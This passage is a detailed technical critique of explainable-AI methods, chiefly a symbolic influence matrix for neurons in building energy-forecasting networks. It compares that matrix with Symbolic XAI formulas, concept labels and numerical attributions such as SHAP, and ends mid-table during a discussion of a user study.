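$$f(X)=\sum_{L \subseteq N}\mu_L, \qquad \mu_L=\sum_{S \subseteq L}(-1)^{|L|-|S|}f(X_S)$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $f(X_S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The term $\mu_L$ is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in $L$ are present. Another version of the method calculates these terms by tracing relevance back through the network's layers, as LRP does.

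A formula can combine features with "and" ($\land$) and "not" ($\neg$). In the simplest version, the formula's relevance is the sum of the terms $\mu_L$ over every group $L$ that makes it true.

The cooling unit from the earlier comparison uses 1 kWh when demand is 1 and capacity is 3, and nothing when either is missing. The terms are therefore 0 for demand alone, 0 for capacity alone and 1 for the pair. "Demand ∧ capacity" gets the full 1 kWh, while "demand ∧ ¬capacity" and "¬demand ∧ capacity" get nothing. SHAP splits the pair's term equally between demand and capacity, and integrated gradients gives it all to demand. The formula avoids this choice and shows that the unit needs both.

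The meaning of a sentence often depends on how its words combine. For a model that judges whether a text is positive, LRP gave high relevance to both "not" and "bad" in the sentence "That was not bad". Symbolic XAI gave high relevance to "not ∧ bad" and low relevance to either word without the other, which indicates that the model was responding to the combination.

The reader can choose the formulas or let the program search for the one that best matches the pattern of terms. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the search returned "¬(Strange it is) ∧ delightfully". Schnake and colleagues ran the search on 36 sentences that use "but" to join two halves with opposite sentiments. The best formula excluded words from the first half in 93.5% of cases and included words from the second half in 83.9%.

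They then gave the model only the second halves of 410 such sentences. Its accuracy fell from 84.63% to 84.39%, a net difference of one sentence. This is consistent with the model ignoring the first half, but doesn't prove it, because the second half of each of these sentences has the same sentiment as the whole. A model that weighed both halves could also do well on the second half alone.

In another experiment, the researchers removed words one at a time, aiming to lower the model's score as fast as possible. They measured the area under the curve of the score, where lower is better. On 170 film-review sentences, the area was −0.39 for Symbolic XAI, 0.14 for LRP and 3.91 for random removal. Part of this advantage is probably due to the procedure, because Symbolic XAI chose the next word after each removal, while LRP ranked all the words once at the start.

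The method also works on images that have first been divided into meaningful parts. In a model that recognizes facial expressions, the formula "mouth ∧ ¬eyes" was important for one happy face and "eyes ∧ ¬mouth" for one sad face. Across many faces, the relevance of "¬mouth" correlated with the model's output after the researchers painted over the mouth. The formula could therefore give an idea of how the model would perform on people wearing face masks.

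The main difficulty is the number of groups. A 20-word sentence has more than a million, so in practice the search uses only groups of up to four words, which leaves about 6,200. For text, the search also limits formulas to runs of consecutive words and at most two uses of "and". These limits keep the formulas short, but the search may miss a pattern that depends on five words or on more complicated logic.

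### Matching the form to the data

| Form | What a symbol stands for | Labelled data or background knowledge | One case or all | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and circles | The approximate share of a neuron's input that comes from one feature | None beyond the feature names | An average over many cases | Tables with named columns |
| Concept label | A kind of thing that activates a neuron | Images with labelled objects, a class hierarchy and new test images | All cases, with one label per neuron | Images |
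| Decision tree | Input values that contributed to a decision | The meaning of each input value | One case per path, many per tree | Inputs with few possible values |
| Logical formula with a score | Parts of the input that are present or absent together | No labels, but the input must have meaningful parts | One case | Short texts and images with a few parts |

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used for concept induction, has 150,528 input values. A symbolic matrix would need a column for each, and a star would mean only that a neuron gives weight to one colour at one position. No fixed set of columns can represent a crosswalk, because it can appear anywhere in the picture. A concept label avoids this problem by describing what the pictures have in common, regardless of where it appears.

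In the energy data, by contrast, the columns already have names, so the stars need no further knowledge. Concept induction would need someone to label thousands of hours with events such as heatwaves, holidays and exam weeks. The labelling could be worthwhile for the heatwave neuron imagined earlier, because one label is easier to read than stars under four different features. But the reasoner could only return events that someone had labelled.

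Formulas could also describe a single energy forecast. For example, "temperature ∧ hour" might show that heat affects the forecast only while the building is occupied. As with SHAP, though, the scores would depend on the values used to replace the missing features.

Stars and concept labels can be combined. In the scene network, the 64 neurons of the last hidden layer feed the ten scene outputs, so a symbolic matrix could have a row for each scene and a column for each neuron. The row for "street" might have three stars under "cross_walk". Only 20 of the columns would currently have confirmed names, and one of those names, "central_reservation", would label a neuron that activates for most images, whatever they show.

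## What can a domain expert read from the matrix?

For energy data, where the columns already have familiar names, Danish and colleagues suggest using the symbolic matrix to check a network against domain knowledge, debug it, choose neurons to prune, and compare models. They also list the influence shares of 25 neurons and describe what the neurons do. The shares usually support the choice of features in these descriptions, though sometimes by a tiny margin. The explanations about weekends, holidays and air conditioning need information that the shares don't contain.

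### Ten buildings and their forecasts

For each building, Danish and colleagues trained fully connected networks, LSTMs and transformers with layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons. Each error below is the gap between forecast and actual use, as a percentage of their average. Each range covers all the networks for the buildings in that row.

| Buildings | Records | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Two student residences, each with over 400 students | January 2019 to July 2023 | 9–16% |
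| House 1 | January 2002 to December 2004 | 45–62% |
| Houses 2, 3 and 4 | March to August 2021 | 28–49% |
| Factory, medical clinic, shop and office | January 2016 to December 2017 | 3–15% |

Accuracy wasn't the aim of the study, but it matters to anyone who reads the matrix, because a neuron can make sense to an engineer even when its network forecasts badly. The clearest of the 25 neurons, with 92% of its input from temperature, belongs to a fully connected network for House 1. Fully connected networks had errors of 55% to 62% for this house, the worst in the study.

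The records also limit what a neuron can have learned. Neuron 9 in a forget gate for House 4 gets 71% of its input from the day of the year, and Danish and colleagues describe it as identifying holidays or seasonal transitions. But House 4 has only six months of data, so each date occurs once and the network couldn't learn that a holiday recurs. It also couldn't tell a change of season from any other gradual change, such as a resident starting to work from home. An engineer who knew the length of the record could catch this, but the row of stars doesn't show that length.

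### Six neurons beside their shares

| Neuron | Features named by Danish and colleagues | Temperature | Hour | Energy use | Day of year | Day of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence 1, neuron 5 | Temperature only | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Residence 1, neuron 3 | Day of week only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Office, neuron 8 | Temperature and hour | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
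| Retail Store, neuron 5 | Temperature and energy use | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Residence 2, neuron 12 | Temperature, hour, energy use and day of year | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Residence 2, neuron 8 | None | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Danish and colleagues write that neuron 5 in Residence 1 "ignores all other features" besides temperature, although those features supply 40% of its input. "Mainly temperature" would be a fair description. An engineer might also count the 15% that comes from the day of the year, which is a rough guide to the weather, and call it a weather neuron.

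Neuron 3 comes from a different network for the same residence. Danish and colleagues say that it becomes active around weekends. Its share of 0.75 for day of the week shows that the day matters, but a neuron that became active on Mondays could have the same share. In an LSTM for the medical clinic, a unit in the input gate also has a share of 0.75 for day of the week, and they link that unit to appointment schedules. The two interpretations differ because of what people know about residences and clinics.

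The clinic's unit is easier to analyse because a gate normally has one weight per feature. If the days are numbered from Monday to Sunday, a positive weight raises the pre-activation steadily through the week and a negative weight lowers it. If the numbering starts on Sunday, Saturday and Sunday are at opposite ends of the scale, so a single weight can't set the weekend apart from the working week. An engineer could settle the question without changing the network by plotting the unit's recorded output for each day.

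According to Danish and colleagues, neuron 8 in the office transformer links temperature and hour, which lets the network detect when heating, cooling and lighting are on. The shares give only weak support for singling out these two features, since the hour has 0.22 and the day of the year 0.20. The data contain the building's total consumption but don't record heating or lighting separately. And if this part of the transformer reads the hour directly, as they describe, the hour's contribution rises or falls steadily from midnight to 11 p.m., so it can't peak during office hours.

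The description of the shop's neuron 5 is wrong about energy use, which has the smallest of the neuron's five shares. Temperature, hour and day of the year tie for the largest share.

In Residence 2, neuron 8's shares for hour, energy use and day of the year are at least as large as neuron 12's, yet Danish and colleagues say that neuron 12 responds to four features at once and neuron 8 responds to none. Neuron 8 uses all five features about equally, though the shares can't show how strongly.

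These six are not a random sample. Of the 25 neurons, 11 are polysemantic, and in ten of those the features that Danish and colleagues name have the largest shares. In four of the ten, though, the last feature they name is at most 0.02 ahead of the first one they leave out. Another 11 of the 25 are monosemantic, although monosemantic neurons make up less than a tenth of every layer they counted. A reader who learned from these examples would expect most neurons to be much easier to read than they are.

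### One row from each network

The published matrix has 32 rows from 30 combinations of building and network type. Most combinations supply one neuron, and the fully connected networks for the residences supply two each. An engineer therefore can't tell from the matrix how many neurons in a layer use temperature, which is the main thing she could learn from a matrix covering a whole layer.

A single row is also a poor basis for comparing models, because a different neuron from the same network could have a completely different row. Neurons can't be matched across networks by number either, since reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change any forecast. A fair comparison would use whole layers, for example by comparing the proportion of neurons in each that draw more than half their input from temperature.

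Even so, an energy engineer might question a pattern in the columns. *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (Arabzadeh and Frank, 2025) reviewed 50 studies that explain forecasts of electricity load, prices or renewable generation. Its list of typical inputs for load forecasting includes past consumption, weather, hour, day of the week and holidays, but not day of the month.

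| Feature | Rows with at least one star, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Hour | 21 |
| Temperature | 19 |
| Energy use | 18 |
| Day of year | 15 |
| Day of month | 11 |
| Day of week | 6 |

Day of the month has stars in almost twice as many rows as day of the week, including ★★★ for one neuron in the shop's network and one in House 3's. All three rows for the medical clinic have a circle for day of the week, although a clinic probably uses much less electricity on days when it is closed.

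This discrepancy could be worth investigating. The networks may have learned an accidental pattern in the dates, or the stars may reflect very little learning. Day of the month averages about 0.5 after scaling, so even its random weight before training could give it a star. Comparing the matrix with that of an untrained network would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Scaling could also explain why energy use has a circle in 14 rows, even though Arabzadeh and Frank call past load the core input. A household's consumption is usually far below its peak. If scaled energy use averages 0.1 and the scaled hour averages 0.5, the hour's share is five times as large when the two weights are equal. But at peak consumption, energy use contributes as much as the hour does at its maximum. An engineer who took the circle to mean that consumption doesn't affect the neuron would be wrong about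 peak hours, which matter most to her.

### Why most neurons count as polysemantic

The headline result is that over 90% of first-layer neurons are polysemantic. Danish and colleagues give counts for 40 first layers, and the proportion ranges from 86% to 98%. It is below 90% in ten of them. Adding up all 40 gives 9,600 neurons:

| Class | Neurons | Proportion | Proportion expected from a normal distribution |
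|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | 508 | 5.3% | 5% |
| Polysemantic | 8,916 | 92.9% | 90% |
| Dead | 176 | 1.8% | 5% |

The last column follows from the z-score cut-offs alone, without a neural network. Dead neurons are probably scarce because entropy has a ceiling. If most neurons in a layer are already close to the maximum, few can be far above the average.

The middle class would be large even if the entropies had some other distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/k^2$ of the values can lie $k$ or more standard deviations from the mean. For $k = 1.645$ the limit is 37%, so at least 63% of the neurons in any layer must be classed as polysemantic.

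Suppose half the neurons in a layer get 96% of their input from temperature and 1% from each of four other features, while the other half get equal input from all five. Their entropies are 0.22 and 1.61, each exactly one standard deviation from the mean. The rule would therefore classify every neuron as polysemantic, even though half of them respond almost entirely to temperature.

Danish and colleagues conclude from their counts that the networks' internal representations are highly entangled. This may be true, but the counts are weak evidence for it, because under this rule most neurons in a layer would count as polysemantic even if each depended almost entirely on one feature. A better test would be the proportion of neurons with one share above a fixed threshold, such as 0.8.

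The counts are also of little use for debugging. For Residence 1, the fully connected network with 512 neurons in its first layer had an average error 12% higher than the one with 64, but the proportion of polysemantic neurons was almost the same (92% and 94%). The labels are of little use for pruning either, because removing every dead neuron from the 40 layers would shrink them by less than 2%, even if it were safe.

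The equivalent class in deeper layers is the multimodal neurons, which combine several upstream sources. The abstract appears to put these at over 90% too, but in the tables they make up 50% to 88% of a layer. The second layer of one House 1 network has 6 unimodal, 12 multimodal and 6 muted neurons. The z-score cut-offs can't have produced this split on their own, because at most 8 of 24 neurons can lie outside them.

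### The same label in different layers

Since the rule is relative to the layer, two neurons with the same entropy can get different labels if they are in different layers. One way to put entropy on a common scale is to calculate $e^{\text{entropy}}$, the number of equally influential features that would give the same entropy. The result is 1 for a neuron that draws on a single feature and 5 for one that draws equally on five.

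| Neuron | Label | Largest share | Entropy | Equivalent number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1, neuron 17 | Monosemantic | 0.92 (temperature) | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Residence 1, neuron 5 | Monosemantic | 0.60 (temperature) | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| House 3, neuron 2 | Polysemantic | 0.44 (day of year) | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| Office, neuron 0 | Monosemantic | 0.35 (hour) | 1.48 | 4.4 |
| House 2, neuron 41 | Polysemantic | 0.34 (temperature) | 1.48 | 4.4 |

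House 3's neuron is more concentrated on one feature than the monosemantic neuron in the office network. The last two neurons are spread about equally across features, but only one of them is polysemantic. An engineer who counted monosemantic neurons to see which building's network was easier to interpret would therefore be counting different things in each network.

The entropy cut-off for labelling a neuron monosemantic can be high, as two neurons from the factory's two-layer network show. Their entropies are 1.53 and 1.57, and their printed z-scores are −0.70 and 0.20, which together imply a layer mean of about 1.56 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. A neuron in that layer would be labelled monosemantic with any entropy below about 1.48, even if it drew on the equivalent of more than four features. No neuron in the layer could be labelled dead, because the cut-off for that label is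 about 1.65, which is above the maximum possible entropy.

Some of the printed z-scores can't be right if they refer to a single layer, because within a layer a neuron with higher entropy must have a higher z-score. For the shop's forget gate, Danish and colleagues list neuron 5 with an entropy of 1.55 and a z-score of −0.40, and neuron 12 with an entropy of 1.50 and a z-score of 0.90. The neurons may come from LSTMs of different widths, in which case even these two shouldn't be compared.

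### What energy forecasters get from numbers

Most explanations in energy forecasting are numerical. Methods that explain an already trained model, most often SHAP, appear in 62% of the studies that Arabzadeh and Frank reviewed. The usual displays are bar charts of feature importance and plots of SHAP values, while methods that show which past hours mattered tend to use heatmaps.

The better studies connect these numbers to a decision. One used SHAP values to identify what drives consumption in peak hours, to help power managers design tariffs that vary with the time of day. Another used LIME to show the operators of a district heating network which inputs mattered at each hour of the forecast. For electricity prices, a "Trust Algorithm" compares the SHAP explanation of each forecast with the model's general behaviour and gives traders a single score for how far to rely on the forecast. All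 these explanations concern a particular forecast or the factors behind consumption. The symbolic matrix describes neurons, so it is further from the decisions a grid operator makes.

Numerical methods also have serious gaps. Only 23% of the studies report how much computing the explanations take, and fewer than 15% give evidence that the explanations are robust. Many include a general chart of feature importance without specifying who should use it or for what. One reviewer selected the studies, so the percentages depend on his judgement, although he rechecked a fifth of his early exclusions.

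Arabzadeh and Frank also rated how relevant each explanation was to its users. A study got the top score if it named a user, such as a grid operator, and a specific decision, even if no such user had seen the explanation. By this standard, Linear Lens would probably get the middle score, since Danish and colleagues mention domain experts and practitioners but don't tie the matrix to a specific energy decision.

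*ForecastExplainer* (Shajalal, Boden and Stevens, 2024) gives residents numerical explanations of forecasts of their household's electricity use. LSTMs were trained to forecast the use of five households from records of separate appliances or areas of the house. The explanations use DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input and passes the differences back through the network to give approximate SHAP values for each appliance and time step. In one house, the water heater and air conditioner contributed most to the daily forecasts, followed by the laundry room. A resident could act on this ranking more easily than on a neuron with three stars for temperature.

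Shajalal and colleagues evaluated the explanations by comparing two rankings of the appliances, one by contribution to the forecast and one by actual share of the household's consumption. The rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 over the five households, where 1 means identical rankings. This measures how well an explanation matches the household, not how faithful it is to the model. For example, the fridge and the toaster contributed most to the weekly forecasts for House 8 in their data. A toaster uses little electricity over a week, but the model may use it as a sign that someone is at home. An explanation that correctly reported this would score lower, and a resident could easily misread it as advice to use the toaster less.

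### The missing test with experts

Danish and colleagues do not report testing the matrix with energy engineers. The 400 people in their user study rated the explanations, but the published description of the participants does not include their occupations. No later study appears to have tested the matrix with domain experts. Research on the numerical methods has a similar gap. Shajalal and colleagues leave studies with smart-home users to future work, and Arabzadeh and Frank call for studies with grid operators and market analysts.

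A useful test would be to give engineers several networks with known faults and count how many faults they find using the matrix, the printed shares or a SHAP chart. A temperature sensor stuck near its minimum for most of the record would probably show up in the matrix, because the low average would reduce temperature's share throughout the layer. A 12-hour shift in all the temperatures would be harder to notice. It would hardly change the average, so the matrix could reveal it only if the network had learned noticeably different weights.

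## How can one check that the symbols describe the network correctly?

Anyone who has a network's weights and data can recalculate the influence shares for its first layer. Danish and colleagues also tested the shares on a small network whose neurons they had designed, and the shares were correct. However, the neuron labels in that test don't follow the published rule, and the researchers don't report testing the stars they give to features for a whole forecast. Numerical attributions also need checking, because some of the best-known methods do little better than guessing at certain tasks.

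### A network with known answers

For the test, Danish and colleagues drew eight inputs independently from a standard normal distribution and calculated a target from the first three:

$$y = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5x_3 + 0.7x_1x_2 + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise. They then designed four hidden neurons, two with one main input each, one with two main inputs, and one that draws on all eight:

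$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= 2.5x_1 + 0.05x_2 + 0.05x_3 + 0.05x_4 + b_1\\
p_2 &= 0.05x_1 + 2.2x_2 + 0.05x_3 + 0.05x_5 + b_2\\
p_3 &= 1.4x_1 + 1.3x_2 + 0.10x_3 + 0.05x_6 + b_3\\
p_4 &= 0.20x_1 + 0.18x_2 + 0.17x_3 + 0.16x_4 + 0.15x_5 + 0.14x_6 + 0.13x_7 + 0.12x_8 + b_4
\end{aligned}$$

The network's prediction combines their activations:

$$\hat{y} = 1.8\,\phi(p_1) + 1.5\,\phi(p_2) + 1.2\,\phi(p_3) + 0.1\,\phi(p_4)$$

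All eight inputs have the same average size, so the expected shares depend only on the weights. For example, $x_1$ should contribute 2.5/2.65 = 0.943 of the input to the first neuron. The researchers trained the network for one epoch, a single pass through the data, and then measured the shares.

| Neuron | Expected shares | Measured shares | Entropy | z-score | Published label | Label under the rule |
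|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | $x_1$ 0.943 | $x_1$ 0.954 | 0.26 | −0.88 | Monosemantic | Polysemantic |
| $p_2$ | $x_2$ 0.936 | $x_2$ 0.937 | 0.33 | −0.78 | Monosemantic | Polysemantic |
| $p_3$ | $x_1$ 0.491, $x_2$ 0.456 | $x_1$ 0.497, $x_2$ 0.452 | 0.93 | 0.05 | Polysemantic | Polysemantic |
| $p_4$ | $x_1$ 0.160, $x_2$ 0.144, $x_3$ 0.136 | $x_1$ 0.168, $x_2$ 0.146, $x_3$ 0.138 | 2.06 | 1.62 | Dead | Polysemantic |

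The measured shares are all within about 0.01 of the expected ones, but this was an easy test. If training started from the designed weights, as the description suggests, the shares mostly reflect the weights the researchers chose. The inputs also share one scale and one zero point, so the test avoids the problem that made December's ranking depend on how the calendar was coded.

The labels are a different matter. None of the four z-scores lies beyond the cut-offs of ±1.645, so all four neurons should be polysemantic.

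No set of weights could have produced the published labels under this rule. The squared z-scores of a layer add up to its number of neurons, here 4, but two monosemantic neurons would need at least 2.71 each, which is more than 4 in total. A single z-score in a layer of four can't exceed √3, or 1.73. A layer would need at least nine neurons to contain two monosemantic neurons and a dead one. The researchers may have labelled the neurons by looking at the shares, which is reasonable for a layer this small but leaves the rule untested. The test also doesn't convert any shares into stars.

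Danish and colleagues also claim that the paths they recovered match the structure of the target equation. The paths they list are $x_1$ through the first neuron, $x_2$ through the second, and both through the third. But the target also depends on $x_3$, falling by 1.5 for each unit increase in $x_3$. In the designed network, every weight between $x_3$ and the prediction is positive, so raising $x_3$ can never lower the prediction. Training changed this little, if at all, since $x_3$ accounts for at most about 6% of the input to each of the three main neurons.

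The paths may therefore describe the network well, but the network hasn't learned the equation. A reader who took the paths as a description of the equation would conclude that $x_3$ doesn't matter. Publishing the network's prediction error would have shown that the network doesn't match the equation.

### What the regression check can show

The regression that Linear Lens runs on polysemantic neurons provides another check, but Danish and colleagues report no $R^2$ for any neuron, including the four in the synthetic test.

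For those four the value is easy to calculate from the designed weights, because the inputs are independent and equally variable. With the suggested threshold of 0.15, the check would select $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the third neuron:

$$R^2 = \frac{1.4^2+1.3^2}{1.4^2+1.3^2+0.10^2+0.05^2} = 0.997$$

For the fourth neuron, only $x_1$ passes the threshold, and $R^2$ is 0.20. The check would have been worth reporting because it would distinguish a neuron with two main inputs from one with eight, which the z-score rule fails to do here.

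A high $R^2$ means that the selected features are enough to reproduce the pre-activation on the recorded data, but the neuron may still depend on omitted features. If an omitted feature has a correlation of 0.95 with a selected one, the regression can reproduce 90% of the omitted feature's variation from the selected one. Hour of the day and energy use could be this strongly correlated in a building with a strict timetable.

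Danish and colleagues write that a high score shows that the features "functionally drive" the neuron, though they later describe the regression more cautiously as a test of consistency with the data. In the first layer, the weights determine which features drive the neuron. Each pre-activation there is a weighted sum of the features, so a regression on all of them would give an $R^2$ of 1 for every neuron, however the network was trained.

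The check also doesn't test how a neuron affects the forecast. In the earlier example of two neurons whose temperature effects cancel, both would have an $R^2$ of 1, although temperature has no effect on the forecast. One could run the regression on the forecast instead, but a low $R^2$ could then mean that the network uses other features or that it uses the selected ones in a nonlinear way.

### Monotonic functions and the order of features

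The argument that a monotonic activation function preserves the order of the features fails because a neuron applies the function to the sum of its products, not to each product. The argument also relies on a formula in which a larger input always gives a larger output, but ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0.

An invented neuron shows how the order can change. It has weights of 0.5 for temperature and −1 for energy use, no bias, and a ReLU. In a cold hour, scaled temperature is 0.2 and scaled energy use is 1.0. In a warm hour, they are 1.0 and 0.1.

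| | Cold hour | Warm hour | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature product | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Energy-use product | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.55 |
| Activation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Change in activation if temperature is set to 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.20 |
| Change in activation if energy use is set to 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.10 |

Energy use has 65% of the influence on the pre-activation, but temperature has twice as much effect on the activation. In the cold hour, the energy product is far larger than needed to switch the neuron off, and the excess does not affect the output.

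Monotonicity guarantees the direction of an effect, so raising a feature with a positive weight can never lower the activation. The symbolic matrix leaves out the signs of the weights, so a reader can't use it to tell whether a feature raises or lowers the activation.

### The dispute over intervention

The removals in that table are interventions, which Danish and colleagues reject because they want to explain the original model, not a modified one. For this reason, they object to Automatic Circuit Discovery, which overwrites activations in a language model and observes the output to find the parts responsible for a behaviour. They also object to explaining neurons through a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into simpler parts, because the user then has to trust another black box.

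The best argument for observational methods is that an intervention can put a network into a state it never reaches in normal operation. An overwritten activation may be too high relative to the rest of the layer, so that later layers respond to a combination of activations that has never occurred before. An engineer who asks why the model forecast a peak last Tuesday wants to know about Tuesday's inputs, and an observational method can answer from the records without experiments on a system in use.

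Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients depend on how a model behaves at a baseline, which may be far from the case being explained. Two models that behave identically for all inputs near that case can therefore get very different attributions if they differ elsewhere.

"Temperature drives the forecast" is a claim about what would happen if the temperature were different. If temperature and energy use always rise and fall together in the records, watching the forecast can't show which of them the network responds to. One can find out, without changing the weights, by running the network again with the temperature two degrees lower and the other inputs unchanged.

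Whether a claim needs to be checked by intervention depends on which part of the network it describes. For a pre-activation in the first layer, the weight already gives the effect of a change in temperature, so an intervention would add nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise treat linear models as an exception in which the attribution methods they tested recover the model's behaviour exactly. A forecast passes through several nonlinear functions, so its response to a change in temperature must be computed by running the network on the changed input or by an equivalent calculation. The observational case is therefore strong for the rows of the symbolic matrix but weak for the stars in a forecast trace.

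Danish and colleagues write that, in the trace for Residence 2, the neurons on the path for an unused feature "have no measurable influence on the forecast", but they describe no measurement. This path ends in the third layer at neuron $n_{23}$, which is also the last neuron on the three-star path for energy use. Holding $n_{23}$ at its average activation and repeating the forecasts would show whether it affects them.

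Some tests come close to satisfying both sides. An engineer could replace an hour's temperature only with temperatures recorded at the same hour and month in other years, which keeps the altered input realistic. Or she could look for pairs of recorded periods that are nearly identical apart from temperature and compare their forecasts. The second test does not alter the data, but six months of data may contain few such pairs.

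### How numerical attributions fail

Different numerical methods often give different answers for the same model. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% reported encountering such disagreements in their daily work. Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, as they did for the cooling unit. But a user who doesn't know what each method measures has little basis for choosing between them.

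*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree. This could spare users from choosing between methods, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that two networks can get the same SHAP value for a feature even when they respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose a forecast depends only on temperature, averages 240 kWh, and is 275 kWh at 25 degrees. SHAP gives temperature +35 kWh whether the forecast is still rising at 25 degrees or peaked at 22 and is now falling. An operator who reads +35 as "warmer means more electricity" would be wrong in the second case.

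Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The values must add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, and if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's value must depend only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses such a method to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a given case, such as rising or falling. For any sufficiently flexible class of models,

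$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the theorem shows that the attribution can't guarantee better results than guessing.

A guarantee has to hold for the worst possible model, but trained networks might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. They proved that, under mild conditions, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the simple functions $ax^n - x$ with a randomly drawn $a$.

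They also trained ten networks from different random starts on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested the attributions by using them to predict whether raising the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

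SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably, and on images every method performed about as well as guessing. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of average values than with one of minimum values, but nobody could have known this in advance.

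These results concern small changes around one case. They don't show that SHAP is wrong about how a forecast differs from the average, which is what it was designed to explain. They also don't favour symbols, because rounding SHAP values to stars would keep the same fault. The theorem doesn't cover influence shares, but a share has no sign, so it doesn't indicate whether the forecast would rise or fall.

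Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: running the model many times on slightly changed inputs. They consider ten pixels that might hold a watermark and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. If a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting this, with no false alarms. By their formula, five runs are enough for a single feature, so an engineer could check almost immediately whether tomorrow's forecast is sensitive to the temperature.

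### Checks for marks and numbers alike

Removing a feature is the most common test of faithfulness. If the explanation is right, removing a feature with three stars or a large SHAP value should change the forecast more than removing one with a circle or a small value. Retraining without the feature would test a different network, which could learn to get the same information from other features.

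In *Validating Explainer Methods*, Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026) applied a removal test and two other tests to estimates of electricity use per square metre for 1,262 Irish households, based on 14 characteristics such as floor area and number of adults. SHAP and LIME explained a model made of many decision trees. The other two methods, a linear regression and an explainable boosting machine, were models that can be read directly. The boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each feature.

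| Method | Model's $R^2$ on new households | Features with consistent attributions | Average stability (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.67 | 14 of 14 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 12 of 14 | 0.63 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.61 | 13 of 14 | 0.72 |
| Linear regression | 0.54 | 2 of 14 | 0.66 |

The removal test replaced each household's most influential feature with that feature's average rather than zero, because zero can have a meaning of its own, such as a house with no residents. In the energy networks, a scaled temperature of zero would mean the coldest hour on record, so the average is a better choice there too.

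Replacing the feature that SHAP ranked as raising the estimate most lowered the estimate by 6% more, on average, than replacing the feature LIME chose. For the features ranked as lowering the estimate most, replacing SHAP's choice changed the estimate by 15% more. The comparison is fair because both methods explained the same model. In the first test, the change for the linear regression was 27% smaller than for SHAP, but the regression describes its own calculation exactly, so this result reflects the model more than the explanation. Replacing a randomly chosen feature would give a useful baseline for all four.

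The other two measures are less convincing. An attribution counts as consistent if it varies by a similar amount in five similar groups of households. A feature could pass even if its attributions were much higher in one group than in another, as long as their spread was the same. For stability, Haag and colleagues sorted similar households into clusters and checked how much the most important features overlapped across clusters. But it may be correct for a model to treat flats and large houses differently, and a method that reported this faithfully would score lower. LIME can also give different explanations for the same household because it creates its altered copies at random, and running it twice is enough to check for this.

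Another check is to compare the explanation with that of an untrained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made this check well known. An explanation that looks the same before and after training can't be showing what the network learned. For the symbolic matrix, suppose the scaled hour averages 0.5, scaled energy use averages 0.1, and the starting weights are spread evenly around zero. Before any training, the hour would have a larger share than energy use in 90% of the neurons. Finding the same proportion in the trained network would not be evidence that it had learned to rely on the hour.

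Retraining the network from several random starts shows how much of an explanation is due to chance. Symbolic matrices must again be compared by whole layers. If the proportion of neurons with three stars for temperature ranged from 10% to 25% across ten networks for the same building, a difference between 12% and 20% for two buildings could easily be due to chance. SHAP values are easier to compare because every network forecasts the same hours from the same features.

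Resampling tests how much the symbols depend on the data rather than on the training. An engineer could draw weeks at random from the records and recalculate the shares a few hundred times with the weights fixed. She would draw whole weeks because neighbouring hours are too alike to count as separate evidence. Beside each mark, she could then give the percentage of resamples in which it stayed the same. For SHAP, she would resample the background cases as well. A mark that never changes can still mislead. For example, temperature would keep its three stars in both of the neurons whose effects cancel, however many weeks she drew.

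## Do people understand symbols better than numbers?

The 400 people who rated Linear Lens mostly agreed that its explanations were clear, but nobody tested whether they had understood them. Other researchers have scored people's answers, though mainly to compare one numerical chart with another. Their results favour displays that show the size and direction of each influence, but the symbolic matrix leaves out the direction. Experiments on health decisions come closer to comparing symbols with numbers. Labels such as "poor" and "excellent" helped people use unfamiliar figures, but they accompanied the figures rather than replacing them.

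### Four hundred ratings

Danish and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and reported the answers as six scores.

| Score | Statements, in short |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic load | The explanation was complex in itself |
| Extraneous load | The presentation made it harder to understand |
| Germane load | It deepened my understanding of the AI system |
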